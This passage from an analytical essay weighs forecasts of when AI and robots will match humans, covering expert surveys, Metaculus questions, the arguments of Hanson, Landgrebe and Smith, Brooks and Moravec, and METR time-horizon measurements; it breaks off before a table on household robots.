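These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Including it moves the experts' overall 50% date to roughly the late 2050s, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

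The definition excludes physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to work in a kitchen. The panel's 2050 date is therefore not a forecast for a machine that can do everything a person can. The institute asked about robotics separately, in an earlier wave.

Researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for HLMI, while the institute's experts, answering more than a year later, gave 2050 for the version of AGI without robots. HLMI should be harder to reach, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree about it probably add some delay, and the rest of the gap must come from the different people and questions. These differences are large enough that we can't work out how much extra time robots need by subtracting one group's date from another's.

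A footnote in the institute's announcement also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is considerably harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so panellists who had this standard in mind would naturally have given later dates.

Forecasting what a panel will agree on is also different from forecasting what will happen. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who thinks rapid progress has almost no chance might still expect a fifth of the panel to say in 2030 that it had happened. The AGI question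 has a milder version of the same problem, because a machine could meet the definition several years before most of the panel accepted that it had.

A much smaller poll gives earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online about AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between about 2029 and 2031. However, 52% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expect it soon must also expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is small, so the percentages are imprecise, and this definition leaves out physical work too.

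### How much does the model car add on Metaculus?

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the "first general AI system", which has to pass a robotics test, was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
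|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour adversarial test in which people can also exchange images and audio |
| Physical work | None | Assembling a model car from its instructions |
| Other tests | Ambiguous sentences, school mathematics and an old video game | Exam questions in many subjects and programming problems |
| Median date, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

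The robot requirement may explain only part of the four years between the dates, because the second question also has a harder conversation test and different exams. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave May 2029 as their median date for passing a long adversarial conversation test alone. If that is still their view, the harder conversation test could account for about nine months of the gap.

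The robot accounts for only some of the remaining three years or so, because a single system also has to pass every part and somebody has to organise the tests. An excellent chatbot from one company and an excellent robot from another would not satisfy the question.

A system must assemble the model car to pass all the tests, so the chance of a successful assembly by any given date is at least as high as the chance of passing everything. If the forecasters are consistent, their median date for a machine that can assemble the car is therefore October 2032 or earlier.

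Assembling a model car is also much narrower than everyday physical work. The parts are known in advance, the instructions come in the box, and the robot doesn't have to handle anything wet or easily hurt. A robot could pass and still be unable to make a bed in a stranger's house. This helps explain why Metaculus forecasters give 2032 while AI researchers give 2098 for every job, although the two groups would probably disagree even if they answered the same question.

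Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. If those forecasts are for the same question, the date moved eight years earlier in about two years and has since moved about one year later.

### Do the right people answer?

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, as did about 10% in 2024. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace argues that these rates are normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results implied a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts paid respondents, sent reminders and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end.

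The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. His complaint is mainly about the questions on risk, but refusals like his would also affect the dates if researchers who think human-level AI is far off were more likely to refuse.

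A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. Since 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, that would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them gave HLMI no chance by 2047 and everyone else agreed with the respondents, the group's chance of HLMI by 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%, which would probably delay the 50% date by a few years. Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the date by many times more than that.

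Other biases probably make the published dates too late. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner than other respondents. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. These staff know the newest systems best but have a financial interest in believing their work will succeed quickly, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

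### How accurate have they been?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, and the evidence from shorter forecasts is mixed. In a New Scientist report reposted by Jimmys Post as *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University says that many AI experts don't have a good record of forecasting AI. The report also cites a finding by Grace and her colleagues that the 2016 respondents did a "fairly good job" on the milestones. But Grace sees little reason to think that the forecasts are highly reliable and treats them as rough estimates.

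The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have been too cautious about software. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert takes. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is 18 minutes short of the experts' median, but more than seven months of the year remained. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If the length doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

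Even if software beats the panel's forecasts, that is no reason to move the forecasts for robots earlier too. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for automating surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers, but earlier dates for automating their own work. The first three jobs all involve handling objects or a vehicle and AI research is mostly done at a computer, but four occupations are too few to establish a pattern.

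## What is the case for a century or more, and how has it held up?

The best-known argument for a wait of a century or more comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human level their fields had covered in twenty years. Most answers implied a wait of one to four centuries. Machines have since improved at language far faster than those answers implied. They have also improved at physical work, but from such a low starting point that the long estimates are harder to rule out there. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that no machine will ever converse as people do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks can sound as pessimistic, but none of his dates is later than 2050.

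### From a percentage to a date

Hanson's method uses one number from each expert, the share f of the distance to human level that their field has covered in 20 years. At that pace, the whole distance takes 20/f years, so 20/f − 20 years are left.

Hanson first did this in 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*, for the use of probability in AI, the area he knew best from his years as a researcher at Lockheed and NASA. He guessed that it had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years, and the few long-serving colleagues he asked roughly agreed. What he had just seen at a conference helps to explain the low figure. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described simple videos, and human judges rated only 27% of its sentences true.

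Over the next five years he put the question to experts in other fields whenever he met them. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because respondents might otherwise have counted only the parts that had since gone well. The table gives some of the answers and the wait each implies.

| Field | Expert and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace | Had progress sped up? |
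|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 | No answer reported |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 | Yes, in the last five years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 | No |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 | Yes, but only in the last five years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | More than 1,980 | Yes |

The method therefore already put physical skill furthest away. Based on these answers, machines would reach human level at language between about 2093 and 2196, at robotics in 2396, and at grasping some time after 3990. The dates now look absurd, at least for language, but the order still looks right.

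Nobody defined the distance that the experts were estimating, and their answers about constraint satisfaction differed widely. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that meets many conditions at once, such as a school timetable with no clashes. Boi Faltings and Kautz both told Hanson that machines had already reached or passed human level at it twenty years earlier. Francesca Rossi, asked about constraint reasoning, said the field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. They may have had different tasks in mind. One answer means machines reached human level by the 1990s and the other puts that almost two centuries away, so the choice of tasks matters as much as anything the experts knew about progress.

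### The same method gives 36 years

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey, then compared the results with Hanson's. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts every answer into the number of years from 2020 until human-level AI (HLAI) and takes the median.

| Who answered | Number of people | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years |
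| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |

The 372 years is simply what a 5% answer from 2012 implies, less the eight years to 2020.

When AI Impacts asked Hanson about the tenfold difference, he said he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in their field and suggested doing the same with the survey. The eight survey respondents with that much experience gave 142 years, four times the figure for all respondents, which accounts for a good part of the difference. But eight is a small sample, and 142 is still well under half of Hanson's 372. Hanson's sample also included fields such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no survey respondent named as their own.

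Veterans and newcomers can reach very different forecasts even when each extrapolates correctly from their own experience. Suppose a field had 100 units to cover twenty years ago, and covered 5 in the first fifteen years and 10 in the last five. A veteran who has been there for all twenty years has seen an average of 0.75 units a year, and so expects the remaining 85 to take about 113 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 2 units a year and expects about 43 years. If the field keeps speeding up, both estimates are too long, the veteran's by much more.

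In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was speeding up, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. This favours the newcomers' shorter estimates, unless the recent speed-up was temporary. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may have been, and that newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen.

Both medians also depend on AI Impacts's choice to count human-level AI as arriving when the median subfield reaches human level. A robot that does housework needs grasping, which Dollar's answer implies would take about two thousand years, while a machine that only has to hold a typed conversation doesn't need grasping at all. The 372-year figure therefore doesn't forecast when either machine will arrive.

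### What "current rates" assumes

The constant rate of progress came from a growing amount of effort. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's first survey answers. If that growth produced 5% of the distance, then 372 more years at the same rate means 18.6 further thousandfold increases, or about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing power. A more careful calculation, with the world economy growing by 3.5% a year and computing getting ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, still gives a factor of between 10⁵³ and 10⁵⁴.

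That is physically impossible, and it should not be necessary, since evolution produced the human brain with far less. So something is wrong with the conversion from percentages to years, most likely the assumption that each percentage point takes as long as the last.

Hanson's method can go badly wrong when growth compounds, as it does with savings. A dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 121 years to reach $100,000, which is 10% of the way to a million. At that point, the method would predict another 1,087 years, but the actual wait is 24. If experts judge progress by what machines can visibly do, and ability grows with inputs that grow exponentially, they will report tiny percentages until shortly before machines reach human level.

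This is a strong objection, but it doesn't provide a date of its own. Ability might not compound like savings. Progress might also depend on ideas that more computing power can't supply, in which case the thousandfold growth wouldn't matter. If computing power stops growing before machines are good enough, the wait could be longer than the experts' percentages imply.

The objection is also weaker for robot bodies than for language. More computing power helps with control and simulation, but it has not made robot fingers stronger or longer-lasting. Extrapolating from twenty years of slow progress is therefore a smaller mistake in mechanical engineering than in language research.

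### What happened in language and in grasping

At Cardie's pace, language should have gone from 20% of the distance in 2013 to 33% in 2026, and at Kautz's, from 10% in 2016 to 15% in 2026. It is hard to find a reasonable measure on which either 2026 figure is right. In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that translation and speech recognition had become usable over the previous twenty years, but that deeper question answering had far to go. Language models now answer follow-up questions on almost any subject and can pass for human in short chats. Hours of expert questioning may still expose them, so language isn't necessarily at 100%, but it is certainly well past a third.

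Re-running the method with today's language models gives a much shorter wait. Suppose a cautious expert says that language research has covered 60% of the distance. That would be a gain of 40 percentage points in the 13 years since Cardie's answer, and at that rate the remaining 40 would take another 13 years. If the expert says 90% instead, the remaining wait is about two years.

The same calculation supports a century less clearly for robots. Legault's estimate of 5% in 2016 would have grown to 7.5% by now at his average pace. If robotics has reached 20%, it has gained 15 points in ten years, and at that pace the remaining 80 will take 53 years. If it has reached only 10%, the rest will take 180 years. Hanson's method gives a century or more only if robotics has gained no more than about nine points since 2016.

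Robots now reliably pick varied goods in warehouses and fold towels. Dollar's figure for grasping would have risen from under 1% to at most 1.6% over the same years, which seems far too small a rise to reflect that progress. But human hands can do much more, such as find a key at the bottom of a bag, so a sceptic could defend a low percentage for grasping much more easily than for language.

Language models also undermined the idea that each subfield has its own distance to cover. Translation, summarising, question answering and casual chat had separate research communities and programs, and a single kind of model overtook most of those programs in a few years. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* says that economists often prefer Hanson's approach, and argues that people who use it tend to assume the easiest tasks for AI in future will resemble the ones it can already do.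 It quotes an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, in which what a computer can do depends on whether a programmer can write out the procedure. Machines that learn from examples got round that limit. Robot foundation models are an attempt to do the same for movement, and it isn't yet clear how far they will succeed.

### Why Hanson still expects a long wait

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his defence of the method in 2019. He granted that researchers who are simply asked for a date tend to say 40 or 50 years, but he didn't think anyone should believe them, because they give much longer times when asked when most people will lose their jobs. The 2023 survey showed the same inconsistency, with forecasts of 2047 for machines able to do every task and 2116 for machines able to do every job. Hanson attributed such inconsistencies to people's tendency to be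 overconfident and neglect messy details when they think about distant, abstract events. Someone who has spent decades on a problem remembers those details and, when shown a program that plays Go better than any human, can list all the simplifications that made Go easier than the real world.

Inconsistent answers show that the direct forecasts are unreliable, but they don't show that the percentages are any better. The constraint researchers showed that the percentages have inconsistencies too. In the 2016 survey, the median direct forecast of human-level machines was 2056, the same as the median date implied by the percentages.

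Hanson's other argument concerns lumpiness, his term for how much of total progress comes in a few big jumps. If everything depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it is 0.5% in the next year and about 5% within ten years. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, the chance within ten years is close to zero, since nobody can make them all at once. Hanson thinks innovation comes mostly from small improvements. He points to the best locomotives, which improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and to academic citations, where the few most-cited papers account for a modest share of the total. In 2019 he thought the current AI boom looked much like earlier ones, and he still expected a wait of at least a century.

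That view was reasonable before language models, and small improvements did contribute a great deal to them. But forecasters need to know how quickly machines will become able to do many tasks at around the same time. A smooth rise in a model's general ability can still look like a jump in the number of jobs it can do if many of those jobs require similar levels of ability.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson later put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come in the next thirty years. The piece is undated, but it mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as demonstrations then in the news, which suggests the early 2020s. The question he was answering covered only learning, reasoning and other intellectual work. He presumably expects physical work to take at least as long, since his own respondents put robotics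 behind language.

The date is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 his sample implies, so it rests on more than the percentages. He reasons partly from his own mistake in 1983, when he read about startling AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level machines must be near, and left graduate school for Silicon Valley. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He also notes that human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, and that AI's share has risen very slowly. He thinks brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains, are slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

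In a small test of the earnings argument, he bet that OpenAI's GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' question on the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), resolved "No", so he lost. A billion dollars is about a thousandth of one percent of the world economy, so he could lose that bet and still be right about 2150. But he had named payment as the sign to watch, and he underestimated how soon people would pay for this technology.

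### A pause that could add centuries

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson gives another reason for a very long wait, unrelated to how hard the problem is. He expects innovation to depend on the size of the world economy, and the economy to shrink once population does. Low birth rates could cause this in roughly thirty years. Innovation would then almost stop, perhaps for many centuries, unless machines had already replaced the missing people.

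To estimate how much progress is left before the pause, he compares two economies of the same size. One doubles every D years and the other halves every H years. Everything the shrinking economy will ever produce, summed over its whole future, equals what the growing one produces in

D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

With D at 23.9 years and H at 60, which corresponds to a world average of about 1.5 children per woman, the formula gives 43 years, and adding the thirty years of growth before the peak brings the total to 73. Faster decline (H = 30) lowers the total to 58, and slower decline (H = 120) raises it to 92. Hanson says the middle case yields as much innovation as continued growth would have brought by about 2097, and he thinks human-level AI will be "quite a challenge" by then.

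Under an argument like this, a small change in a forecaster's confidence can move her median forecast by centuries. If she gives human-level AI a 55% chance of arriving before the pause, her median falls some time this century. If she lowers that chance to 45%, her median moves to after the pause, which might be the 2400s.

The argument is weakest in assuming that only people, or machines fully equal to them, can keep innovation going. Machines that did a third of the work in a laboratory would partly make up for a smaller workforce without matching people at everything. A commenter on the post also doubts that innovation depends on population as strictly as the model requires, since historically, innovation seems to have allowed populations to grow.

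### Could conversation be impossible for a machine?

Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, don't expect a long wait. They expect the thing never to happen. They made the case about conversation in a 2019 paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence*, and extended it in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

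1. To converse as people do, a machine must cope with whatever the other person brings up.
2. What people say depends on their history, their intentions and the situation, and any remark can change the subject or the purpose of the conversation. The brain that produces it is a complex system whose behaviour does not settle into a fixed pattern.
3. A computer can only run a mathematical model. Somebody has to write the model down, or the computer has to learn it from data.
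4. Nobody can write down equations that describe such a system well enough to imitate it.
5. A learned model is reliable only when new cases resemble its training data. Conversations keep producing situations unlike any before, so no sample of them is ever representative.
6. Therefore no computer can master human conversation in full generality, however powerful it becomes.

They accept that machines can do well in narrow settings, such as a conversation with a limited topic.

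Turing's 1950 paper considered a precursor of this argument, which held that people can't be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every possible situation. Turing answered that a lack of known rules doesn't show that there are none. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. This is a good answer to the claim that a program can't produce unpredictable behaviour. It helps less against step 5, because a language model has to learn the pattern behind behaviour from a sample of it, and in Turing's example that seems hopeless.

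Step 5 has a different problem: it seems to rule out people too. A child hears a finite number of sentences, from a few people in a few places, and grows into an adult who can talk to strangers about things that did not exist when the child learned to speak. People can evidently generalise from an unrepresentative sample. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a brain is a living system and isn't running a mathematical model. But their case then depends on the claim that computers can't approximate what the brain does, rather than on the sampling argument.

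The approximation doesn't have to be perfect, either. To pass for human, a machine needs only to give replies that a person might have given, not predict what a particular person would say next. People misunderstand each other, lose track of the conversation and change the subject when they're stuck, so a machine that sometimes does the same can still pass.

GPT-4.5's results don't strictly refute the argument, because five minutes of small talk is a long way from full generality. A machine that withstood two hours of questions from experts would be much stronger evidence, though Landgrebe and Smith could still say that a third hour might have exposed it. No finite test can settle a claim about every possible conversation. This makes the claim of limited use to forecasters, since it could be true even if machines passed every test that anyone has time to run. Only something like Harnad's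 lifetime test comes close to what Landgrebe and Smith say is impossible.

### How Brooks's predictions have fared

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most are of the form "no earlier than" a given year, a few are "by" a given year, and some are "not in my lifetime". In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, Brooks tidied up the list and scored several items early.

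| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, deployed systems 2025 | Language models arguably meet it |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
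| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No lab demonstration yet, according to Brooks |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct already |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the vehicle to just inside the front door | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployed no earlier than 2028 | Brooks counts the 2028 date as correct already |
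| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old does | Not in my lifetime | Open |

Brooks's conversational prediction has held up well. The best chatbots already fooled about half of their questioners in short tests in 2023, and such systems were in everyday use by 2025. Some were on sale before 2025, so his date was, if anything, slightly late. It was still a very good forecast for someone known as a pessimist, and he made it when most chatbots lost track of a conversation within a few lines.

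He is surely right about care of the elderly as well. He says no one has given a solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot doing even one of the tasks, and that deploying one that does several by the start of 2028 would take a miracle. He thinks the date he gave in 2018 was far too optimistic, because he had expected governments to fund the basic research and they didn't. For parcels, he notes that food-delivery robots still need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third to take over remotely when they get into trouble.

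The scoring is more lenient on Brooks than it looks, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks still deserves credit for making the prediction in 2018, when many companies were promising the same things within a few years. A long run of correct "no earlier than" predictions shows that the optimists were wrong about the near future, but it provides very little evidence about whether robots will need another ten years or another hundred.

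Brooks sometimes treats these "no earlier than" dates as forecasts of arrival. He writes that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because nobody has shown the ability in a laboratory. Slow progress can't prove a "no earlier than" date wrong. Presumably he means that he now expects the products later than those dates, which is a new forecast.

Brooks also allows himself what he calls "hemming and hawing". When something arrives sooner than he predicted but in a different form from the one its promoters promised, he wants to claim that he was accurate. Waymo's taxis have no driver, for example, but remote staff can tell a confused car what to do, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. This is a fair objection, because people had promised cars that needed no such help. He is also generous to Waymo, and counts its service as driverless when he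 scores his prediction about fifty cities. Still, deciding after the event what a prediction meant makes it easier to claim that it was right. If a robot were to clean houses by 2030 with an operator stepping in twice a day, Brooks and the robot's maker would probably disagree about whose prediction was right.

Brooks's verdict on home robots is the most open to dispute. He writes that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. Physical Intelligence had already tried its tidying robot in unfamiliar homes, and Figure has since reported that its humanoid finished just over half of the chores it attempted in such homes. These tests were more than staged demonstrations, but neither shows a robot coping with the steps, narrow gaps and clutter of almost any American house, so Brooks can fairly say that his standard remains unmet. The results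 wouldn't make his 2018 prediction wrong, because it allowed for a lab demonstration from 2026 onward.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks made a firmer prediction about hands. He expects the dexterity of robots that customers can actually deploy to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless someone develops new kinds of mechanical system. Unlike most of his 2018 list, the prediction about hands could be clearly proved wrong within ten years. He also hopes for dexterous hands by 2040, so he would be right on both counts only if they arrived in the roughly four years between those dates.

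Brooks defines "not in my lifetime" as not before 2050, which is little more than 23 years away, so it isn't a claim about centuries. He chose that year because his last promised update is on 1 January 2050, a few days after he turns 95. By his dates, the dog-like robot could come two years sooner. A forecaster could accept all his dates and still expect robots to match people at housework in the 2050s.

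## What is the case for decades or less, and what could break it?

Forecasts of human-level robots within a few decades mostly extend a trend. Older forecasts use the falling price of computing power, and newer ones use the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. If household robots improved as fast as language models have at software work, they could become able to reliably complete a full day of chores between 2031 and 2035. At the slower pace of Tesla's driving software, that would take until about 2050. Nobody has shown that household robots follow either trend.

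### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, made the best-known forecast from computing power. He compared one small part of the nervous system with software that does the same job, then scaled up to the whole brain. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) gives his steps:

1. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
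2. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that efficient software needs at least 100 computer instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS).
3. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry. Matching it takes 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.
4. A home computer in 2008 managed about 10,000 MIPS, so it needed to become 10,000 times faster. That is just over 13 doublings.

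With one doubling every 18 months to two years, 13 doublings take 20 to 27 years. Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. According to a record at Elon University, he had already told Wired in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots.

The weakest step is the third, which assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation". But even if the brain needs ten times as much computing as he thought, machines would need only 3.3 more doublings to match it, which would take about five to seven years. His own estimate of the brain's computing has changed by a factor of ten. In 1988 he put it at 10 trillion operations a second and expected machines to catch up in about 2028, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia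 artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026).

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. He was roughly right about the hardware. A high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 performs about 80 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions a second he estimated were needed.

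He was wrong about what robots would do with the computing power. He expected human-sized robots to be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners are now common, but robots can still do only parts of the work of taking out the rubbish. Lack of computing power can't explain the delay, because he thought 20,000 MIPS would be enough for such a robot.

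Moravec also got the order of abilities wrong. He expected robots to go through lizard, mouse and monkey stages, learning to move and handle things first and to reason abstractly last. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), he now says he expected programmers to write each ability as a separate module, and was surprised by how quickly neural networks could pass the Turing test. But he told New York magazine in July 2026 that his 1988 forecast was more or less on course.

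Moravec's arithmetic covers the computing needed to run a brain, but not the experience needed to train one. In an exchange with Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he accepted that intuitive skills need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as fast computers, but his chart did not include that knowledge. Language models could get the knowledge they needed from the internet but robots can't, which is probably the main reason human-like conversation came before human-like physical skill.

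Hanson asked whether Moravec's argument meant that AI would progress faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs. He meant it to sound absurd, but in language research, a few companies with enormous computers did overtake many specialist groups. Nothing similar has happened yet in robotics.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". His forecast is now the standard warning about optimists. People often date it to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), a history of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives 1960. The twenty years had passed by 1985 on either date, and machines still can't do all the work a person can.

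In context, Simon's forecast was less extreme than it sounds. He was discussing which jobs people would keep, and expected their advantage to be greatest in work that requires handling rough surroundings flexibly and in some face-to-face services. He was right about the first, but he thought people would keep such work because they were relatively cheap at it, not because machines would be unable to do it.

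Other pioneers made similar mistakes. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected machines to take more than 50 years to reach adult human-level intelligence. John McCarthy reportedly said in 1978 that domestic robots were between 5 and 500 years away.

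Simon had no way to measure how far the programs of his day were from human ability. Moravec measured computing power and assumed that ability would follow. A newer method measures ability directly, but only for work done at a computer.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human professional. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If h is the horizon, t the length of a task and p the chance of success, the curve is

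p/(1 − p) = e^(β × log₂(h/t)).

The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a typical value of about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by almost half.

METR estimates that the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction two months later cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

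METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because there are too few tasks long enough to test the best models. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimated time horizon.

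A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which matches METR's data, and the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter. A model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. This estimate extends the curve well beyond the range METR can check, but the drop is large enough to matter.

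Other measures also show rapid progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on more realistic work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI answers to over 6,000 kinds of job task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, which they call an upper bound.

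All three measures cover software, text and similar work at a computer. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear success criteria. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical work. Models in their study had the highest success rate in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, compared with about 50% for legal work, but the installation, maintenance and repair tasks covered only the written parts of those jobs, such as a repair plan.

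### Would robots follow the same trend?

METR found that time horizons differ greatly between fields, but their growth rates differ less. In mid-2025, models could handle tasks of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. For tasks that involve finding and clicking things on a screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

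Driving was the only physical task in the comparison. METR used a different method for it and estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubles about every 20 months. That is much slower than for software tasks, even though Tesla can collect data from a large fleet that its customers paid for. A self-driving car also needs no hands and makes almost no deliberate contact with objects.

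The table applies these rates to a household robot. It assumes that today's best robot succeeds half the time at chores that take a person five minutes, which is loosely based on Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes. The target is an eight-hour day of chores.

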